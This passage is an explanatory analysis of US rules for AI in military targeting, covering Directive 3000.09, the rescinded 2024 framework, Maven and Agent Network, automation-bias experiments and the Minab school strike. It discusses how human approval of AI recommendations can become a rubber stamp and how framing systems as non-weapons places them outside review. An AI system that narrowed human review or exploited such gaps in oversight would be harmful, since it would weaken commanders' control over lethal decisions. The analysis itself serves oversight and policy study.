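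A single drone that performed all these functions and then attacked by itself would need senior review. If the Army divides the functions among several machines and has a person choose the target at the end, the Directive applies only to the weapon, even if that person just accepts what the other machines have produced. While the framework was in force, it still covered the other machines, because it deferred to the Directive only on AI in weapons. Agencies had to check those machines' software against the framework's ordinary rules on prohibited and high-impact uses.

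## Which rules covered AI that recommends targets but does not fire?

The Army's Project Convergence was an exercise, but American commands now do similar work in real operations with the Maven Smart System. This software finds and ranks targets for people to approve. The Directive does not ordinarily apply to such software. The 2024 framework applied to it until June 2026, with requirements that depended on what the software was recommending. The law of war and the military's own targeting rules apply to any strike, regardless of how staff found the target.

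### How Maven turns data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir, an American software company, later extended it to combine data from many sources and recommend military moves. Since late 2024, Maven has included Claude, Anthropic's language model. By March 2026, every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg planned to make it a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding.

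Suppose a commander wants to stop missile attacks from one province. Maven gathers drone footage and other intelligence, and a component called Target Workbench sorts and correlates it. A vehicle in a video and a radio signal from the same field might become one entry. Staff can then search for one kind of target, such as missile batteries, and see the results on a digital map. People approve the final action, with a legal review and a commander's authorisation, according to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026).

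Generative AI could add another step by ranking targets. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), an excerpt from a news report, describes how a defence official said this might work. Staff would give the system a list of possible targets, ask which to strike first, and vet the answer. A ranking is harder to vet than a sighting because an analyst can check footage to see whether a vehicle is a launcher, but not to see where it should rank on the list.

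By the time the commander approves a target, the software has already affected which reports are grouped together, which candidates appear on the map and in what order. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that policymakers have paid little attention to such software because they wrongly presume that it preserves human judgment. The paper says these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

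### Why the Directive ordinarily doesn't apply

The Directive's rules on testing, controls and approval do not apply to Maven. They exclude systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven has no warhead and launches nothing. A commander who receives its list of missile batteries still has to order someone to attack them with a separate weapon. The AI Ethical Principles, which the Directive repeats, still apply to Maven because they cover the Pentagon's AI in general.

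Some members of Congress seem to read the Directive the same way. In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* described a House plan to make the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI that influences decisions on the use of force. The plan expressly included target development, engagement recommendations and "weaponeering" (matching a weapon to a target). The plan would be less necessary if the Directive already covered such software, although legislators sometimes write a rule just to remove doubt.

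#### Could the software be part of the weapon?

The main counter-argument is that software which selects targets for a connected weapon is part of that weapon. The Pentagon's dictionary gives this some support by defining a weapon system as, roughly, one or more weapons plus the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. The Directive also allows for weapons spread across a network, since one of its exemptions covers a defensive weapon located away from the site it protects. The Department of Defense defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which fairly describes what Maven does.

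An artillery battery doesn't need Maven to be "self-sufficient", because it can fire at coordinates that an observer reads out over the radio. This kind of software also has uses besides attacks. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, looks at using it to resupply artillery units with ammunition and to plan daily air sorties, a process that now takes 72 hours. And if supplying a weapon with targets were enough to make a system part of it, the Directive's exclusion for unarmed platforms would exclude very little, because surveillance drones routinely supply weapons with targets.

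Whether Directive 3000.09 covers the software should depend on what happens between the recommendation and the launch. Suppose Maven recommends striking a radar, an officer approves the strike, and a soldier types the coordinates into a launcher. The Directive does not cover the software in this case. If an electronic link replaces the soldier, one could call the software and the launcher a single weapon system. But that system would be semi-autonomous, because the officer still selects the target, and semi-autonomous systems need no senior review.

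If the link also replaced the officer, so that the launcher fired at whatever Maven recommended, the combination would meet the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Buying Maven and the launcher under separate contracts shouldn't change that. The counter-argument therefore seems right about this arrangement, and about any weapon that cannot work without the software, but wrong about Maven as the Pentagon describes its use.

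Treating Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would have brought it under the Directive's general standards, but would probably also have taken it out of the 2024 framework's high-impact rules while that framework was in force.

Tan expects the boundary to become harder to draw because individual weapons may become parts of a larger network of connected platforms, and the autonomy may no longer lie mainly in the weapon. A policy whose scope depends on whether something is a weapon system would then miss much of the relevant autonomy.

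### One program, four outputs

The framework applied to uses of AI, so different rules could cover different uses of the same program, even on the same day. Suppose an American headquarters abroad was running a targeting program in early 2026, after the deadline for the minimum practices. The program used drone footage, intercepted calls and informants' reports to nominate three targets: a named man as a militia commander, a truck as a rocket launcher and a house as a weapons store. It then estimated that five civilians were in the house.

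| Output | Listed high-impact activity | General high-impact test | Collateral damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man commands a militia | Probably, as classifying an individual as a security threat | Met if the output was a principal basis for the strike | Did not apply |
| The truck is a rocket launcher | None for vehicles | Met on the same condition | Did not apply |
| The house is a weapons store | None for buildings | Met on the same condition | Did not apply to the label |
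| Five civilians are in the house | None for the count itself | Probably met if the commander relied on the count | Applied |

#### The man

The listed activity was classifying someone as a "known or suspected terrorist, insider threat, or other national security threat". A militia commander who plans attacks on American troops fits that description. A colonel in a foreign army is a less obvious case. In a war he is a lawful target because of his position, and a program that identifies him as a colonel is arguably not classifying him as a threat.

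If analysts had put the man on a target list months earlier and the program only found him, the answer was also unclear, because finding someone is not the same as classifying him. Unless the separate item on real-time biometrics applied, the headquarters would have had to use the general test.

#### The truck

In the truck case, the use of the program was high-impact if its output was "a principal basis" for the strike, which could depend on how busy the analysts were. Analysts with 60 nominations to check in a ten-hour shift would have ten minutes for each, and could hardly say that they had reached most of their conclusions on other evidence. A use that was not high-impact on a quiet day could therefore become high-impact during an offensive, even if the software had not changed.

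The reason for the strike could also matter. If planners wanted to hit the truck because they thought the militia commander was driving it, he was the real target. The strike would then have relied on the program's classification of him, and the listed item should have applied to that classification even though the nomination named only a vehicle.

#### The house

None of the listed items covered buildings directly, but one might have applied. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* also presumed AI to be high-impact when it was the "sole means" of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis (analysis ready for its readers to use). The presumption could apply if the program wrote the whole report on the house and sent it to the planners, though it is unclear whether a target nomination counts as finished intelligence. If an analyst rewrote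 two paragraphs, the presumption would arguably no longer apply, because the AI would not have been the only means of producing the report.

#### The five civilians

The estimate is the clearest case because the collateral damage rule covered it directly. The rule's coverage is less certain if staff made the official estimate by hand and used the program's count only to decide which targets were worth pursuing. But the rule applied at any time before a physical attack, and an early count can affect which houses anyone looks at later, so the better reading is that the rule covered this use too.

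The civilian count also depended on whom the program classified as a fighter. Suppose it detected nine people at the house and labelled four of them as militiamen, leaving five civilians. If one of the four was actually a farmer, the program would have counted him as an enemy and underestimated the harm to civilians. The listed high-impact item probably covered the four labels, because they classified individuals, while the collateral damage rule covered the estimate derived from them. Tests of the head count alone would not have caught the mistake, because the total of nine was correct.

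A headquarters could in theory have followed the minimum practices for the man and ignored them for the truck. The framework encouraged agencies to apply the practices, where practicable, to uses that were not high-impact too. For a single program with one set of users, that would often have been simpler than sorting its outputs into two categories.

### Rules that apply to any strike

Under the law of war, people who act on a software recommendation must still distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. But CNN reported, in a story carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, that the law sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, and largely leaves the choice of tools to them.

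*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether they should. A lawful attack might still divide a coalition or lead local people to stop helping an army. No fixed rule determines whether forces should strike, so it is hard to see how engineers would test whether targeting software had answered that question correctly.

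Rules of engagement can address some of these concerns. They are orders on when and how military units may use force, and they can be stricter than the law, for example by requiring a general's approval for any strike near a hospital. They bind the units that receive them whether or not AI proposed the target. They differ between operations, and the military keeps most of them secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any current ones mention AI.

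The collateral damage methodology is a procedure of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Staff check whether the target or anything near it is on a list of protected places, work out what the explosion would reach, and see whether a different weapon or angle of attack would do less harm. If people would still be at risk, staff estimate how many. The procedure predates the 2024 framework by well over a decade and did not depend on it, so rescinding the framework should not have ended it. The rescission did remove the White House's separate conditions for using AI in these estimates.

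The Pentagon also has a department-wide civilian harm policy, DoD Instruction 3000.17. Myers (2023) reported on the policy that December in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. The instruction appears to remain officially in force, but the administration has tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian casualties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the Pentagon needs Congress to change the law before it can close the center.

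The action plan behind the policy describes this approach as scalable to a conflict with a major power. But David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency was unlikely to be useful against China, where the pace and scale would be so different. AI might address part of his objection if it let staff check for civilians as fast as other software produced targets. The quality of those checks would then matter even more.

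The Pentagon also gives staff lower-level instructions on particular tools. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* cites an anonymous source who described a list of dos and don'ts for a new generative AI tool. One item apparently told staff not to use generative AI for targeting decisions "without human validation". If the account is accurate, this rule is more direct than anything in the Directive, but it concerns a general-purpose tool, not Maven, and the account does not explain what validation requires.

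### The new targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out the military's formal steps for a strike. It guides commanders but binds them less strictly than an order does. In *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, the watchdog group POGO counts the military's protocols among the most established in government but urges Congress to find out whether Pentagon leaders followed them.

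The public can read only the 2018 edition. The Pentagon approved a new one in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported on its contents on 25 June, according to a software company's blog post, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026).

The fullest available account of the Bloomberg report is a Beninese newspaper article, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). According to the article, a human operator initiates every action under existing procedures, whereas the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and took account of recent operations and progress in AI. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that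 military leaders keep control of each engagement.

Wondrasek quotes the doctrine's phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and takes it to mean that a human no longer always pulls the trigger. The quoted words don't go that far, because an "action" could be an attack but could equally be sending a surveillance drone back for a second look or opening a file on a new target. Amoussou's version, in which AI may start "some steps" of the process, suggests something closer to these last two examples than to an attack.

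The Directive also limits what the new doctrine can allow, because it requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine on autonomous weapons "in accordance with this directive". If AI started an attack on a target that no operator had selected, the rules on senior review would apply regardless of the doctrine. The Directive sets no such limit on steps that stop short of an attack.

Wondrasek writes that the new doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and has a section on reducing civilian harm. It also acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. The warning resembles the framework's requirement to counter automation bias, but the framework required agencies to set up a process.

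### AI agents that plan and carry out several steps

An AI agent is software that pursues a task through several steps with little human help. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored report, describes agents that analyse data, make decisions and act, and it lists operational control among the difficulties they create. The Pentagon had already launched Thunderforge, a project to bring more AI into military planning, in March 2025. According to Amoussou, it combines intelligence with battlefield sensor data to help commanders decide, and commanders still make the final decision on using weapons.

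Agent Network, a newer project, goes further into targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office is building it with three combatant commands, according to MyChesCo's *Pentagon Expands AI Targeting Tools Under New Acceleration Push*. The Department of War says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also says in its announcement that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

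The assurance depends on what "select" means. In ordinary speech, a commander who picks one of three options does the selecting. Under the Directive's broader definition, an agent that finds three radars and offers them for attack does at least part of it. Agent Network isn't an autonomous weapon on that account, because a semi-autonomous weapon may do as much. But readers can learn little from the assurance about how much of the work the agents do.

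Suppose an AI agent notices a new radar signal, sends an unarmed drone to look, identifies the radar, picks an aircraft and a bomb to attack it, and drafts the order. The Directive would not ordinarily cover any of these steps, since the agent isn't a weapon system and the drone is unarmed. If an officer reviews the draft and approves the attack on that radar, the officer has selected the target.

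The case would be different if the officer had told the agent that morning to attack any radar that appeared in a certain valley, and the agent then sent orders straight to armed drones. "Any radar" is a type of target, not a specific group, so the agent and the drones together should count as an autonomous weapon system and go to senior review. A military service might object that the agent was only planning software and the drones only carried out its instructions. Tan thinks it is unclear how the Directive's definitions apply to such uses of AI, and wants the Pentagon to clarify this when it updates them.

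The 2024 framework required agencies to review each "use" of AI, but did not specify whether an AI agent's chain of steps was one use or several. An agency could have argued that neither sending a drone to take another look nor drafting an order for an officer to read created a significant risk, even though the whole chain might have been a principal basis for an attack.

The choice would also have affected testing. If each of the agent's five steps is right 95 percent of the time, and errors in one step don't affect the others, all five will be right only about 77 percent of the time. An agency that tested the steps separately could have passed each one and still fielded an agent that made a mistake in nearly a quarter of its plans. The framework required testing in "a realistic context", which was a good reason to test all five steps together, though the framework did not expressly require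 that.

CSIS's *Lost in Definition* makes a broader version of this criticism, that rules written for narrow uses of AI can miss how agents change who has authority and who is accountable. In the radar example, five people might once have done the five steps, and each could have noticed a mistake in an earlier step. When an agent does them all, the officer who approves the order may be the first person to look at any of the steps.

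## Does human approval of AI-recommended targets amount to judgment?

An officer who approves recommended targets adds a safeguard only if the officer can recognize bad recommendations and does reject them. The Directive and the 2024 framework both relied on people to do this. In experiments, people have done it fairly well when they could check the advice for themselves and badly when they couldn't. In the 2026 war in Iran, people approved at least one target that they should have rejected.

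### Experiments with wrong advice

Critics worry most about automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants looked at scanning results for several people and had to say which one was a terrorist. Essentially nobody in the group without help chose person C, but 35 percent did in the group told that an AI had identified C, and all of them said they had trusted the AI. The effect is large, but the participants may have had little other information.

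Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much bigger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They showed ten pictures of aircraft to each of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so in 23 percent of those rounds.

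People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 19 percent for those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 percent as familiarity grew, and fell to 22 percent for those most familiar. These figures include switches that improved the answer, so they are not error rates.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked as showing enemies and others civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants didn't know this. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had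 told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and their decision about killing 61.9 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent after a disagreement, barely better than chance. If the robot disagreed equally often with right and wrong answers, these figures imply that participants gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they still exercised some judgment. In a second experiment, which varied how human the robot seemed, participants again reversed most of their decisions when it disagreed.

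Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military targeting, and participants could not check their memory once the marks had disappeared. A commander with an hour of drone footage is in a better position than the participants were, but one who sees only a label on a map may not be.

### Future officers did better

The best evidence on military personnel comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on the aircraft task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

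In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1 percent), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3 percent).

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that testing was unfinished (4.6 percent). The public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

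Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52 percent, which is close to guessing on a two-way choice. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this gap in accuracy. The cadets' results also may not apply to experienced officers working through a long list of targets during a war, because the cadets were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

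Another reason for caution is that participants in the three studies that measured switching gave an answer before they received any advice. With targeting software, staff often first learn of a target when the software puts it on the map, so a reviewer may have no earlier opinion to defend.

None of these experiments tested advice from a language model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent, conversational text may worsen automation bias, but it has no military data. The worry is reasonable because a language model can also give reasons for its conclusion, such as a paragraph on why a building is a headquarters. Those reasons may be just as wrong as the conclusion and take longer to check than the label "hostile," which a reviewer can compare with a picture of an aircraft.

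### When people reject good advice

The opposite error, rejecting good advice from a machine, can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule requiring crews to defer to the machine would have saved that aircraft but done harm in other cases.

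Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice.

These two figures probably overstate the problem. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, about 44 percent of them with an AI adviser, or about 519 advised rounds in all. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer after the AI recommended the same one would count as having rejected good advice. The raw rates for following bad advice (3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public) have a related problem, since about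 half the rounds came with good advice. The adjusted estimates are a better guide.

Better software still needs scrutiny, but may discourage it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense because someone who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

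### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

Many accounts report that American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but nobody has shown publicly that AI proposed them all. NOTUS reported that Claude, the language model inside Maven, had helped orchestrate the attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, but another Decoder article said it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The safest conclusion is that AI contributed to a large but unknown share of the targeting.

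Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. He also said that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). No public evidence contradicts him. But humans also made the final decisions in the drone experiment, and they followed random advice more than half the time.

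### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

#### What investigators reportedly found

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October 2026. The public knows about its findings only from officials and others who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

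The school building used to be part of a neighbouring Iranian military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One (2026). The two central failures were that staff missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that military computer systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. By July, an official had told CNN, in a story carried by the broadcaster KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

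These accounts are broadly consistent, and the error they describe could have led to the strike without any AI, because targeting staff using paper maps and the same outdated records might have chosen the same building.

#### What people infer about AI

The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI was to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Public information does not establish whether Claude processed information about the school.

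The most specific account of AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources whom Bloomberg described as involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The sources also said some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. If they are right, this is automation bias in a real operation. But the sources are anonymous, and their account does not establish whether less trusting staff would have found the mistake.

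Defense One concluded more broadly that the strike indicates Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate it. The strike does show that validation failed, but it is less clear that speed was the cause, because the record had been wrong for about ten years and people had plenty of time to correct it.

Others blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final call. Neither view rules out a role for AI. People who trust a recommendation too much are at fault, but the software has still contributed by turning an old label into a recommendation.

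Human approval adds little if it relies on the same information as the AI's recommendation. An officer who doubted Maven's recommendation and looked the site up in the military's records would have found the same false label, and might have felt reassured.

Better information was easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a school website, an entry in a local business listing and playground markings visible in satellite images from the months before the strike. A reviewer with internet access who was told to check could plausibly have found the website in a few minutes.

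Bloomberg also reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. The 2024 framework, still in force that day, required trained staff to oversee any AI that estimated civilian harm, but that rule did not require anyone to check for civilians at the school if AI was not used to do so.

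### How many minutes for each target?

The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran campaign is not public, so any estimate of review time depends on an assumption about staffing. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day, they would have 14,400 minutes (20 × 12 × 60) to divide among the day's targets.

The figure of 20 has some basis. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. But those 20 people did more than review targets, and the Iran campaign may have had far more staff.

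For the number of targets, the table uses the reported 1,000 on the first day, Harding's figure of 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and the White House's count of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which the Arms Control Association reported. It also includes a smaller operation in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. According to Airwars, American forces struck more than 85 targets there that staff had identified with Maven's help.

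| Period | Targets a day | Minutes per target, one reviewer each (assumes 20 staff) | Minutes per reviewer, three on each target (assumes 20 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 14 | 5 |
| Iran, average of first 11 days | 500 | 29 | 10 |
| Iran, average of first 38 days | 342 | 42 | 14 |
| Iraq and Syria, one night in 2024 | 85 | 169 | 56 |

The last column assumes that an analyst, a lawyer and a civilian-harm specialist must each review every target. With 20 reviewers, each of the three would have had about five minutes per target on the first day in Iran. The time available depends on how many reviewers there are and who must approve. With 2,000 reviewers, each target could have received 24 hours of one person's time. If one commander had personally approved all 1,000 targets without sleeping, each would have received 86 seconds.

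These figures may be too pessimistic for the first day, because planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war. If the same 20 people had reviewed 1,000 targets over the previous 30 days, they could have spent more than seven hours on each. The table is more relevant to targets that staff found and struck on the same day, such as a missile launcher that had just moved.

Early reports claimed that operators of Lavender, an Israeli program that suggests people as targets, had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. A commander who accepts weak evidence can approve a bad target even after an hour's discussion.

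An organisation can also teach its staff to trust a machine too much. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. An operator who follows such a practice is doing what the organisation expects, so warning individuals about automation bias won't be enough.

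### How AI could improve judgment

People make deadly mistakes without AI. Lawfare cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. Lawfare argues that the problem in the Minab case is not whether the Pentagon used AI in its targeting.

In *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), Mishra, Pandey and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification and unintended harm to civilians. They describe software that can pause an attack when it detects people passing through an area or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. Supporters also told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that AI systems can keep records for people to audit later, which would make it easier to reconstruct what an approving officer saw.

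The Minab strike is itself an argument for better software. If the Los Angeles Times account is right, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Software that linked that observation to the target record could have stopped the strike. A program can compare thousands of old records with recent satellite images, which no targeting staff would have time to do by hand.

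Because AI doesn't get tired, it is reasonable to expect it to catch some things that tired analysts miss. But Mishra and colleagues offer no measurements for their claims, and no public study appears to show how many fatigue errors AI prevents in targeting. The Vincennes case is evidence that a machine can be right when a stressed crew is wrong, but it is only one case.

The experiments can't settle the question either, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and real software may be much more accurate. If a program were right 95 percent of the time and an unaided officer 80 percent, the officer would make fewer mistakes by always following the program. But approval would then be a formality, and about 50 targets in a list of 1,000 would still be wrong. Human review is meant to catch some of those 50 without rejecting too many of the other 950.

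### What would make approval more than a signature

The person approving a target needs enough time to examine the evidence and follow up any doubts. Neither the Directive nor the 2024 framework sets a minimum. Any single number would be arbitrary, since five minutes may be plenty for a tank in an open field but far too little for a building in a city. But a headquarters could limit how many targets each reviewer handles in a shift, and slow its targeting when it reaches that limit.

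Information independent of the AI is probably the most important condition for approval to count as judgment, and neither document required it for each target. The framework did require agencies to attach a warning when they circulated intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. An officer who read the warning would know that no second source had confirmed the analysis, but would still not have one. The framework's "independent" evaluation checked the software, so it would not have revealed that a particular building had become a school.

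AI can make later checks even less independent if it also prepares the material for them. Air Force Times reports that Maven uses Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who begins with that draft may repeat its factual mistakes. An independent check would require someone to review the original footage or consult a source the software had not used.

The reviewer must also be able to refuse. The law of war already requires a commander to reject an unlawful target, even if the software recommends it. The framework added clear human accountability, a process for referring difficult cases to senior leaders and a protected way for operators to report problems. None of these expressly allowed a junior analyst to delay a strike while checking a doubtful label. The Directive lets senior officials refuse a weapon before it enters service, but that power does not help an analyst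 who doubts a particular target.

Counting how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations would be useful. If they approved all 1,000 recommendations in a day, the software might have been excellent, or the reviewers might have stopped judging. A headquarters could find out by having new analysts check a sample of the approved targets against different sources. Neither the 2024 framework nor Directive 3000.09 required such an audit.

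Both documents came closest to requiring the last condition, that reviewers know how often and in what circumstances the software is wrong. The framework required realistic testing for high-impact uses, training on expected failures, and monitoring, with the results passed on to operators. The Directive also has testing and training rules, but they do not ordinarily cover Maven.

Neither document required the reviewer to see an error rate for the particular kind of recommendation on the screen, and an average across all kinds can mislead. Air Force Times gives 2024 figures of about 60 percent accuracy for Maven, falling below 30 percent in poor conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven has changed a great deal since then, and its current error rates are not public. Even a very low error rate for recognising buildings in images would not have revealed the problem at Minab,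 where the building was real but the record of its use was out of date. For that, reviewers would have needed to know how often the military's own target records are wrong.

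## Which rules remain since the framework was rescinded in June 2026?

The law of war, the rules of engagement, the Pentagon's targeting procedures and DoD Directive 3000.09 all remained in force when the 2024 framework was rescinded on 5 June 2026. The rescission ended the framework's rules on testing, training and oversight, which were the main public White House rules on software that recommends targets. President Trump ordered a replacement policy and an update of the Directive, both by 3 September. No updated Directive appears to be public, and it is unclear whether officials have finished the new policy.

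### From January 2025 to June 2026

Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the framework stayed in effect for more than sixteen months afterwards. That order, Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, had called for a national security memorandum on AI, which became NSM-25. Three days after revoking the order, Trump told his advisers in Executive Order 14179 to review what agencies had done under it, and to have them suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

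Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what officials have issued under it, and neither of Trump's orders withdrew NSM-25. The best evidence that the memorandum stayed in force is that Trump rescinded it in June 2026, which he would hardly have needed to do if it had lapsed. Still, a department might reasonably have hesitated to spend much on rules that the White House was reviewing.

The Office of Management and Budget had already changed the rules for the government's other uses of AI on 3 April 2025, when it replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. This was 19 days before the framework's minimum practices were due. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so the change did not lift the framework's conditions on targeting software.

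Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum in January 2026 that called for an "AI-first" fighting force across all Pentagon components, NOTUS reported. One of its projects was Agent Network, whose AI agents turn intelligence into options for commanders. The memorandum also provided for a board that could waive non-statutory requirements that slow AI down. The board has no power over a White House framework, but the Directive's senior review is only Pentagon policy, and the Deputy Secretary, who ranks below Hegseth, can already waive it. There is no public sign that the board has waived a senior review.

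### What NSPM-11 orders

The parts of NSPM-11 that affect weapons and targeting are mostly instructions to write something else:

| Section | What the President ordered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | The Pentagon updates the Directive, then reviews it every year | 3 September 2026 |
| 3(c) | Officials issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | 3 September 2026 |
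| 3(d) | A classified annex deals with sensitive matters | 3 September 2026 |
| 3(e) | Departments bring their own policies into line and review them yearly | After the new guidance, with no date |
| 3(f) | NSM-25 "and associated guidance" cease to apply | Immediately |
| 5(c) | The Pentagon and the intelligence chief develop a curriculum on using AI and understanding its limits | 3 October 2026 |
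| 5(e) | Defence and intelligence officials write a strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 |
| 5(f) | Defence and intelligence officials submit standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 |

Trump ended the old rules immediately and gave officials 90 days to write new ones. In the meantime, agencies had only the general policy statements in NSPM-11 and whatever rules of their own they had kept.

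The phrase "associated guidance" almost certainly includes the framework, which the White House issued alongside NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase covers guidance that departments wrote themselves, such as the Pentagon's guidance on the minimum practices. Section 3(e) directs departments to update their own policies later, which would make little sense if section 3(f) had already cancelled them all. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles date from 2020, so they can hardly count as guidance associated with a 2024 memorandum.

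#### Controllable AI

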